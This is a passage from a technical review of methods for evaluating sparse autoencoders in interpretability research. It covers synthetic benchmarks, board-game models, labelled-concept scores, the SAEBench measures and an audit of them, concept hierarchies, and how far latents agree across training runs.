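Training can also miss both the true features and the distorted ones that the loss is supposed to favour. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on nested features, in which some features tend to occur only with others. In the simplest case, with two features, the best solution is known to merge them. None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary or merged the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's best match had a similarity of only 0.5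 to 0.7. About ten times as many latents were active as there were features present, which suggests that the sparsity penalty had too little effect. Plascencia covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so the others may behave differently.

### A larger and more realistic benchmark

Most of these experiments use independent features, which no language model is likely to have. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where each example contains 34 features on average. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees of parents and children. Within a tree, siblings never occur together (just as "dog" and "bird" can't both describe one animal), and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The features also have weak random correlations, and their frequencies range from 40% down to about 0.05%.

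The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably smaller than the list of true features. The best it can do is to recover a quarter of them. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present at once, which makes 25 a natural choice for L0. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark's web page, lists these average scores:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | Similarity of matched directions, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 |
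|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Matryoshka SAE detected features best, consistent with its purpose of reducing absorption, although three other designs reconstructed the activations better. No design came close to perfect detection, but linear probes trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A single weighted sum can therefore detect these features very well, so the form of the encoder does not explain why the SAEs fall short on this dataset.

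As in the first-letter experiments, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, and no L0 made both nearly perfect. The best L0 also depends on the measure. When L0 rose from 20 to 25, BatchTopK's directions improved very slightly, but its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Someone who needs accurate directions for editing a model might therefore choose a different SAE from someone who needs a reliable detector.

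Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They find the direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. They had the best reconstruction in the table and the worst detection. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As the number of dimensions fell, the features overlapped more and the other designs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its directions and detection got worse. It seems to exploit accidental overlaps by using whichever directions happen to fit the remainder.

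Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more powerful encoders may generally overfit in this way. Choi and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule, since their method searches even harder for good latent values and still recovered the features. However, their 16 datasets had no correlations or hierarchy, which made the task easier in that respect.

The ranking of the designs is less certain than the small differences between training runs suggest. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark and found TopK the best and Matryoshka the worst. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK. They adapted parts of the training to the benchmark, including a special loss that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs, whereas Korznikov and colleagues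 reused the settings from their smaller test. The two studies also match directions by different rules. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from tuning and measurement rather than the designs.

### Networks that learned games and formal languages

Networks trained on tasks with exact rules are a step closer to real language models because their activations come from actual computation. Researchers still know a great deal about what the inputs mean.

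In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from written lists of moves. A simple program can work out the position after every move, which supplies thousands of labels, such as "there is a knight on F3", that the model never saw. The researchers measured how well the best single latent predicted each property and how much of the board the latents revealed together. The SAEs captured a good part of the position but did clearly worse than linear probes trained on the labels. This was a more direct test of whether a new training method improved the latents than reconstruction error and L0, which most comparisons relied on at the time.

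Researchers choose which properties of the board to treat as the true features, but a model may represent the board in other terms. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that a model trained on Othello moves stored the state of the board, but linear probes for black and white pieces performed poorly. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes then worked very well, and editing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves as predicted.

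Suppose an SAE latent tracked "my piece on D4" perfectly but was scored against the label "black piece on D4". If black and white are equally likely to be on the move, half of the latent's activity would coincide with a black piece on D4, and the latent would be active for half of the black pieces there. Its F1 would be 0.5, even though it matched the model's own variable exactly. Labels defined relative to the player to move would avoid this problem, but they still cover only the position. A model might also represent which lines of pieces a move would flip, and a latent for that would receive no credit.

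Formal languages allow similar tests because their grammars are exact. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models that had learned nested brackets, arithmetic expressions or a simplified English grammar. They often found interpretable latents, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. A latent that correlated with a property of the input also did not always affect the model's output.

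A grammar gives all the factors that generate its strings, but it doesn't determine which of them a trained network uses. For example, after the string "( [ [", a model can choose the correct closing bracket using only the type of the last open one, which is square. A latent might still closely track the nesting depth, which is 3, because depth is a real property of the string and affects many things about it. If the model doesn't use depth to choose the next bracket, editing that latent won't change the choice.

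Small networks whose solution is known in advance avoid this problem, and researchers have used them to test methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. However, these networks are much simpler than any network trained on ordinary text.

### From artificial data to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on their benchmark has little chance of working on a real language model, because the benchmark satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction. This holds only if real activations are at least as difficult in other respects. The benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If Gemma-2-2B has far fewer features than that, its activations could be easier to decompose than the benchmark's.

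Training can also affect which features overlap. A network could learn nearly perpendicular directions for features that often occur together and overlapping directions for features that never do. Random directions lack this arrangement, so an SAE trained on data built from them faces interference that a real network might have learned to avoid. Korznikov and colleagues assume that adding realistic correlations would only make their test harder, but it might not if the directions were adapted to those correlations.

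The artificial results therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of a real model's features an SAE recovers. The 7–9% figure describes one dataset, and the same kind of SAE can recover far more or far less with different settings. The results do show that high explained variance, even at the right L0, does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the true features. One counterexample is enough to show this, whether or not real activations resemble the artificial ones.

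Success on artificial data is weak evidence about real networks until it holds on other data. Korznikov and colleagues believe that TopK's success is an artefact of their simple setup, because on real activations TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with partly random components. Those scores don't measure recovery, so they can't show whether TopK finds true features in a language model. A more direct reason for caution is that the fully modified SAE of Nelson and colleagues lost its advantage when they moved from artificial data to Pythia-160M. For a wide range of independent features, Choi and colleagues have ruled out too little information in the data as an explanation for failure. If their method failed on a language model, the more likely explanations would be that the model's features depend on each other in ways the artificial data left out, or that the model's activations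 are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

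## Comparisons with concepts that people have labelled

Researchers don't have a list of a network's true features, but they can label its inputs for particular concepts. For example, they can collect texts that mention an animal and texts that don't, run the network on both sets, and look for a latent, or a small group of latents, that is active only on the first. Such comparisons use real activations instead of artificial ones, but they cover only the concepts that somebody thought to label.

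### Scoring a latent against a label

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts mention an animal, and that 50 of those mention a dog. A latent is active on 48 of the dog texts and on two recipes for hot dogs. Against the label "animal", its precision is 48/50, or 0.96, but its recall is only 48/200, or 0.24. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.38

The latent's precision, recall and F1 against the label "dog" are all 0.96. A low score can therefore arise simply because the label is broader than the latent.

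If the dictionary has separate latents for cats, horses and other animals, a few of them together may cover the label "animal". Researchers measure this with k-sparse probing, which picks the k latents most relevant to a label and trains a linear probe on those alone. With k = 1, the result depends on a single latent. With a larger k, the probe uses the labels to learn how to combine several latents, whereas people hoped the SAE would isolate the concept without labels.

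*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) points out some weaknesses of F1. A score of 0.8 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67, but if a label applies to 80% of the texts, a latent that is active on every text scores 0.89. F1 also ignores how strongly a latent activates, so one that is strongly active on animals and weakly active on everything else scores poorly, even though a higher threshold would make it a good detector.

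### Three meanings of "learned"

Zhang and colleagues treat concepts and latents as sets of inputs and distinguish three standards for having learned a concept. A latent detects a concept if it is active on all of the concept's inputs, even if it is also active on others. It separates the concept if it is also inactive on all other inputs in the data. It approximates the concept if this match also holds, within a chosen error, for activations outside the data.

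Detection alone is a weak standard, because a latent that is always active detects every concept. Separation depends on the choice of data. If the data contain only dogs, cats and cars, a latent for fur separates the pets from the cars perfectly, but it would also be active on a fur coat. A perfect F1 on a labelled dataset therefore shows separation on that dataset, but doesn't show approximation.

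The same standards apply to a group of latents, which selects the inputs that activate all of them. One ReLU latent can separate a concept only if a flat boundary in activation space divides it from everything else, but several latents can exclude neighbouring concepts on different sides. When Zhang and colleagues surrounded one concept with others in a two-dimensional simulation, a single latent reached an F1 of 0.41 and seven together reached 0.89. On activations from an image model, five latents raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. So a low score for the best single latent does not show that the dictionary lacks the concept.

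### Supervised dictionaries

A dictionary's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a good dictionary would have scored. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a supervised dictionary, a set of directions computed from labelled examples, and compared SAEs with it. They used the task of completing sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", where the right answer is the indirect object, Anna. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in about 99% of cases.

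They labelled each sentence with the name of the object (Anna), the name of the subject (Paul) and which of the two comes first. They chose these labels because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small does the task in 2022. The model detects which name occurs twice and where, turns its attention away from that name, and copies the other one. The labels therefore describe variables that the network uses as well as concepts that people understand.

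The direction for "the object is Anna" is the average activation over sentences with that object, minus the average m over all sentences. Adding up the directions for one sentence approximates its activation:

x ≈ m + u(object: Anna) + u(subject: Paul) + u(order: object first)

If no linear probe can predict a label from the activations, the directions for that label shrink to zero with enough data, so an irrelevant label does little harm.

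Makelov and colleagues applied three tests:

- **Approximation.** They replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked that the model still preferred Anna. They then removed the reconstructions and kept only the average and the leftover error, which should destroy the preference.
- **Control.** They changed Anna to Maria by subtracting one direction and adding another. An edit counted as correct if the model's next word was the same as when they inserted the activation from a real sentence about Maria.
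- **Interpretability.** They checked whether the meaning of each direction fitted its role in the computation that Wang and colleagues had described.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three. To compare SAEs fairly, Makelov and colleagues allowed changes to any two latents in the main control test, usually removing one and adding another, rather than requiring one latent for each name. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of names and order, could otherwise have passed by swapping the whole activation.

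ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed the relevant information well but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text did poorly at both reconstruction and control. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8 for some label or combination of labels, but the researchers chose the best-fitting label for each latent afterwards and called this analysis exploratory.

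The TopK SAEs show that a sparse decomposition can recover usable variables without labels. But they were trained only on sentences of this one kind, and the researchers set the number of active latents to three, the number of labels. Someone exploring an unfamiliar computation would have neither advantage. In another task, Makelov and colleagues used SAEs trained on the general data of a small model that writes children's stories. Changing as many as eight latents did not achieve the full effect of the supervised edit.

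### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also found two failures. One is occlusion, in which an SAE learns latents for one attribute and misses another that shares the same activations. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) used both the object's name and the subject's name to decide where to attend, and removing either had a similar effect on the model's answer. Yet with the best settings, the SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the object names but only 10% of the subject names.

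The likely cause is that the directions for object names were slightly longer. Squared error grows with the square of length, so omitting a direction that is 10% longer adds 21% more error. The SAEs found more subject names as the researchers subtracted more of the object directions from the activations. A small difference in length can therefore make an SAE miss a variable that is just as important to the network.

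Over-splitting occurs when an SAE uses many latents for a property that has only two values. For example, the order of the names is either object first or subject first, but the SAEs often had ten or more latents for this property. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order, and the sets had little overlap and no clear meaning. The splits described earlier, such as the one into capital and lowercase letters, were different because each part was easy to describe.

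SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other data split the order of the names in ways more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting cannot fully explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the over-splitting with artificial activations that formed two round clouds. Even with unlimited data, a suitably random SAE with enough latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud. They add that over-splitting is not necessarily a failure, because the best sparse description of the model's internal states may not include the order of the names.

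### SAEBench

Few tasks have been analysed as thoroughly as this one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, gave up the detailed check in exchange for breadth. They evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
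| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | How well the best few latents classify labelled texts |
| Feature absorption | How often other latents take over from the main latents for a first letter |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone |
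| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on the wrong property |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

In a typical SCR test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting gender. Researchers then remove the latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.75, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 0.90, the score is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

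Better reconstruction at a given sparsity, which most new designs had aimed for, did not reliably improve other results. Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at the L0 values people normally use, they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and explanation scores in every design, but they worsened absorption and, in most designs, SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that SCR worsened because of feature splitting, which would spread a concept over more latents than the test removes.

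Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work, in which case its low scores are due to the model rather than the SAEs.

Training details can also reverse a ranking. In the online release that preceded the paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in other designs. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result arose because many latents were never active.

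### An audit of the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines five of the eight measures, along with sae-probes, a later and larger version of sparse probing. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench.

In one test, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. With one latent, this threshold was 0.004 for sae-probes and 0.035 for the original probing measure. For TPP with ten latents removed, it was about 0.04, more than the average score of 0.025.

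In another test, researchers removed 500 latents from SAEs at different stages of training. The SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants, each with three seeds, and could confidently distinguish them on only seven of 34 scores. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

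Chanin tested whether the scores track real quality by building versions of three measures for SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, and applying them to 35 SAEs. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. The probing tasks used combinations of features, some of them too rare to expect the SAEs to learn.

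| Measure | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.55 (1 latent) | 0.82 (16 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 removed) | −0.64 (500 removed) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 removed) | 0.60 (500 removed) |

TPP's correlation was 0.60, but it was even higher (0.71) for features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which makes the 0.60 less reassuring. Even with ten latents removed, a dictionary of the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures. Matryoshka SAEs had led on five measures, including these two, so that result is now weaker, but their lead on absorption, RAVEL and probing still counts in their favour.

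Chanin found that sae-probes was the most reliable measure. It uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five and tunes each probe more carefully. But a mediocre dictionary can still get a good probing score. In the artificial data, probes with 16 latents classified single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

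Probing also doesn't use the decoder directions. When Chanin shuffled these directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent added the wrong one, sparse probing accuracy stayed at 0.86, but the RAVEL score, which depends on edits, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A latent's match with a label is therefore evidence about when the latent is active, not about whether its direction is right.

### Hierarchies of concepts

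A dictionary that followed human categories would have an "animal" latent that is active whenever the "dog" latent is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and on image activations from Google's Gemma-4, then looked for such structure in them.

For five of the six, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity. They then checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether the children of one parent were alike, and whether parents and children were strongly active together. They used the similarity of the images that activate a latent as a stand-in for human judgement.

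In a TopK SAE on CLIP, about a third of the latents belonged to a hierarchy, usually with only two levels. The links often made sense. In one hierarchy from a Matryoshka SAE, "birds" included "chickens", which included roosters, hens and eggs. "Birds" also included angels, probably because of the wings. Only this Matryoshka design, which nests limits on the number of active latents instead of groups of latents, produced many chains of more than two levels. In an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, parent and child latents were active together by design, but the children were rarely more specific than the parents.

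Even when a parent and child were both active, their strengths were often poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in which a strongly active child weakens its parent without turning it off. Some differences in strength are reasonable, because a photograph can clearly show an egg but give little evidence that a chicken laid it. The 90% rule also excludes pairs with a lot of ordinary absorption, so these results only describe pairs with less of it.

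Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from human hierarchies of words and spellings. They looked for latents in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that matched 1,614 pairs of nested concepts, such as tokens that start with "tw" and tokens that start with "t". The latents preserved the nesting for only 0.8% of the pairs. In 39% of cases both concepts had the same latent, and in 29% the two latents were not nested. For example, the latent for "tw" fell under the one for "w".

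When they started from the latents, they did find sensible hierarchies. If the broader latent was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the narrower latent's concept was a kind of the broader one's in 70% of the pairs they tested. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But most nested latents fell under ones active on more than 10% of tokens, and in that group the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one in 3% of the pairs tested.

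### Explaining a mismatch

When no latent matches a label, we can't tell from an F1 score whether the SAE missed a feature, the network uses different concepts than people do, or someone chose a poor label.

The first letters of words show how the explanations can combine. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. More than half covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but were active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter second or slightly later. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean". "The letter near the start" would be a better label, although no simple description fitted these latents well. One description of the "b" latent scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens but only 0.55 on the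 whole vocabulary, because the sample contained too few of the tokens that the description misclassified.

Many of the tokens that these broad latents missed were foreign words, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". A linear probe trained on the labels was right on 97% of the tokens that the latents detected but on only 36% of those they missed, so the network itself seems to encode the first letter of the missed words weakly. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, the probe classified "short" correctly when the main latent for "S" did not activate, so that error came from the SAE.

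A probe is a quick first check, but its success does not show that the network uses the information. If a supervised dictionary passes the control test, that is evidence that the network uses the variable, and an SAE that lacks the variable has missed something the network uses.

Changing the activations or the SAE can also help show whether a mismatch comes from the network or the SAE. In the occlusion case, weakening the object names made latents for the subject names appear, which suggests that the SAE's objective caused the occlusion. Retraining with new seeds is less informative, because an odd split that recurs may reflect either the network or a bias shared by all SAEs with that objective.

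Researchers can test the labels by replacing them with others. Makelov and colleagues labelled each sentence by its first, second and third name, which seems as natural as labelling the object, the subject and their order. The resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour badly. A sum of one direction for each place cannot represent which of the first two names occurs again, because that depends on comparing the names. As with the labels for black and white pieces in Othello, a low score against these labels would not be evidence against an SAE.

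Grandien and colleagues found a grouping that probably comes from the network. In an SAE for CLIP, one "pool" latent was the parent of latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These make little sense as a visual category, but CLIP learned from images paired with captions, where "pool" can mean water or the game. If the captions are the cause, the grouping should not appear in an image model trained without text.

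## Do repeated decompositions agree?

If a network has one true list of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. Researchers can test this on any network, without labels or artificial data. They train the SAE again with one thing changed, such as the random seed, the number of latents or the training text, and count how many of the original latents the new SAE also learns.

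In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Their reasons are partly practical, since describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work that someone has to repeat for every new SAE if the latents don't recur.

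### Matching latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. The Hungarian algorithm matches latents across runs by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

For example, suppose runs A and B have two latents each. A1 has a similarity of 0.95 to B1 and 0.2 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 to B1 and 0.3 to B2. If each latent in run A is matched to its nearest neighbour in run B, both are matched to B1, and both pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.95 + 0.3 is more than 0.2 + 0.8, so only A1 passes the threshold. The two rules give different results when one run uses two latents where the other uses one, but this seems to be uncommon. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules on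 the same SAEs and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

Most studies use a threshold of 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient, as the "blue square" example showed, but far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a direction's best match among 16,384 random ones has a similarity of about 0.14.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when latents are active. Two latents count as shared only if both runs pair them and both similarities are at least 0.7.

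*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside two looser measures, the average similarity of each latent's best match and the share of latents with any match above 0.7. These measures can differ a lot for the same pair of SAEs. An average similarity of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a match at 0.8, so all of them pass the threshold, or that 80% match perfectly and the rest not at all.

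### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. The share of latents that appeared in only one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero, so they expect that some latents would never recur. Nine runs are too few to settle this, because if an SAE learns a real feature in only 5% of runs, there is a 66% chance that none of eight other runs will contain it.

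Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. The average latent had a match in about three quarters of the other runs, but about half recurred in at least 95% of them and about a tenth in at most 5%. A feature that turned up in 5% of runs would almost certainly appear at least once in 95 more, so the latents that rarely recurred may include real features that SAEs seldom learn.

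Agreement also depended on the SAE's design. The "hierarchical TopK" design in the table trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
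| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps to explain why two earlier reports, both on ReLU SAEs, were more optimistic. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that their GPT-2 SAEs were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the SAE loss, and suspect that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes the problem worse.

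Both seed studies found less agreement when more latents could be active. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of latents that almost never recurred rose from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents can be active, so it is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Song and colleagues reached a different ranking. They compared seven designs on Pythia-160M, and TopK and BatchTopK agreed the most across runs. They measured agreement as the average similarity, ignoring sign, between latents in the best one-to-one pairing, and TopK scored about 0.80. Many latents in the ordinary ReLU SAE were almost never active, which lowered its average. For each design, they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so an SAE tuned for reconstruction might score lower.

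An average similarity also needs a baseline, because even unrelated dictionaries score above zero. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares every agreement score with the score of random dictionaries. In experiments with limited training, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random value, so dictionaries from different seeds would have matched about as poorly as random ones if training had stopped when the loss levelled off. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when latents were active and on their effects improved more slowly.

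Longer training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

### Which latents fail to recur

Rare latents recur less often than common ones. Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAEs by how often they were active. In the rarest group, matched latents had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 in the most common group. In the GPT-2 study, latents that almost never recurred were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, while those that nearly always recurred were active on 0.44%. However, Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of unshared latents that were active more often than the typical shared one.

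An experiment on artificial data suggests why frequency matters. Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as the 1.4th power of its frequency, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many latents. Rare groups had far fewer latents than features, so each run could cover them differently.

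A latent that fails to recur may still be easy to describe. One of the Pythia latents was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't with 87% accuracy. The latent's counterpart in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the contrast was large. On average, latents shared by more runs had better descriptions. The example still shows that one run can miss a feature that people would recognise.

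Gerasimov and colleagues also found differences in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of latents that almost never recurred, but in 11% of descriptions of those that nearly always did. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%.

They also removed latents from the reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-2's predictions became. To allow for the difference in frequency, they removed four times as many of the latents that rarely recurred, but this still did much less damage. The dictionary's reproducible part therefore carries most of what the network needs to predict ordinary text. However, the damage is an average over many tokens, so a latent that matters only on unusual inputs would also look unimportant.

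Runs may disagree because some features share a small region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Separate runs learned the other 80 almost identically, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorems don't apply when so many features lie in one plane, and each run can cover the plane with different directions.

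In GPT-2, the directions that failed to recur also occupied a smaller region than the others, and the region found in one run fitted those of other runs well. But its effective size was about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. So Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism that can cause disagreement, without claiming that it explains every case.

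Some of the disagreement comes from the SAE method itself. Choi and colleagues' Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning searches for the best latent values instead of using an encoder. In four vision and language settings, its results agreed better between seeds than those of six SAE designs. Compared with the average of the six, agreement was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for latent values. As a simpler remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE.

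### Changing the size

When two SAEs differ in size, the larger dictionary has to contain something that the smaller one lacks. It could add features that the smaller SAE missed or describe the same information in finer pieces. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish these two cases.

The method adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures the change in error. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to 0, so this latent captures something the smaller SAE missed. Adding one that contributes (2, 0) changes the reconstruction to (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the smaller SAE already represents that part. Leask and colleagues call the first kind a novel latent and the second a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction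 latent can still be useful if it replaces its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its best match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7. For two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.4 better separated novel latents from the rest.

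Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding those latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs containing the phrase than on other inputs, whereas the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had therefore missed the feature, rather than covering it with a broader latent.

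The remaining 879 latents of the larger SAE had close matches. Since the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, some of its latents must be the nearest match for more than one of the 879, as expected from feature splitting. Other latents in the larger SAE closely matched several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

Leask and colleagues investigated the combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs learned 2,304 meta-latents from the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active for each direction. The parts of the Einstein latent included scientists, Germany, fame, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

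In a test of these decompositions, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's parts and chose which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so the model had to tell Einstein from something like rugby, which is much easier than telling him from another physicist. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

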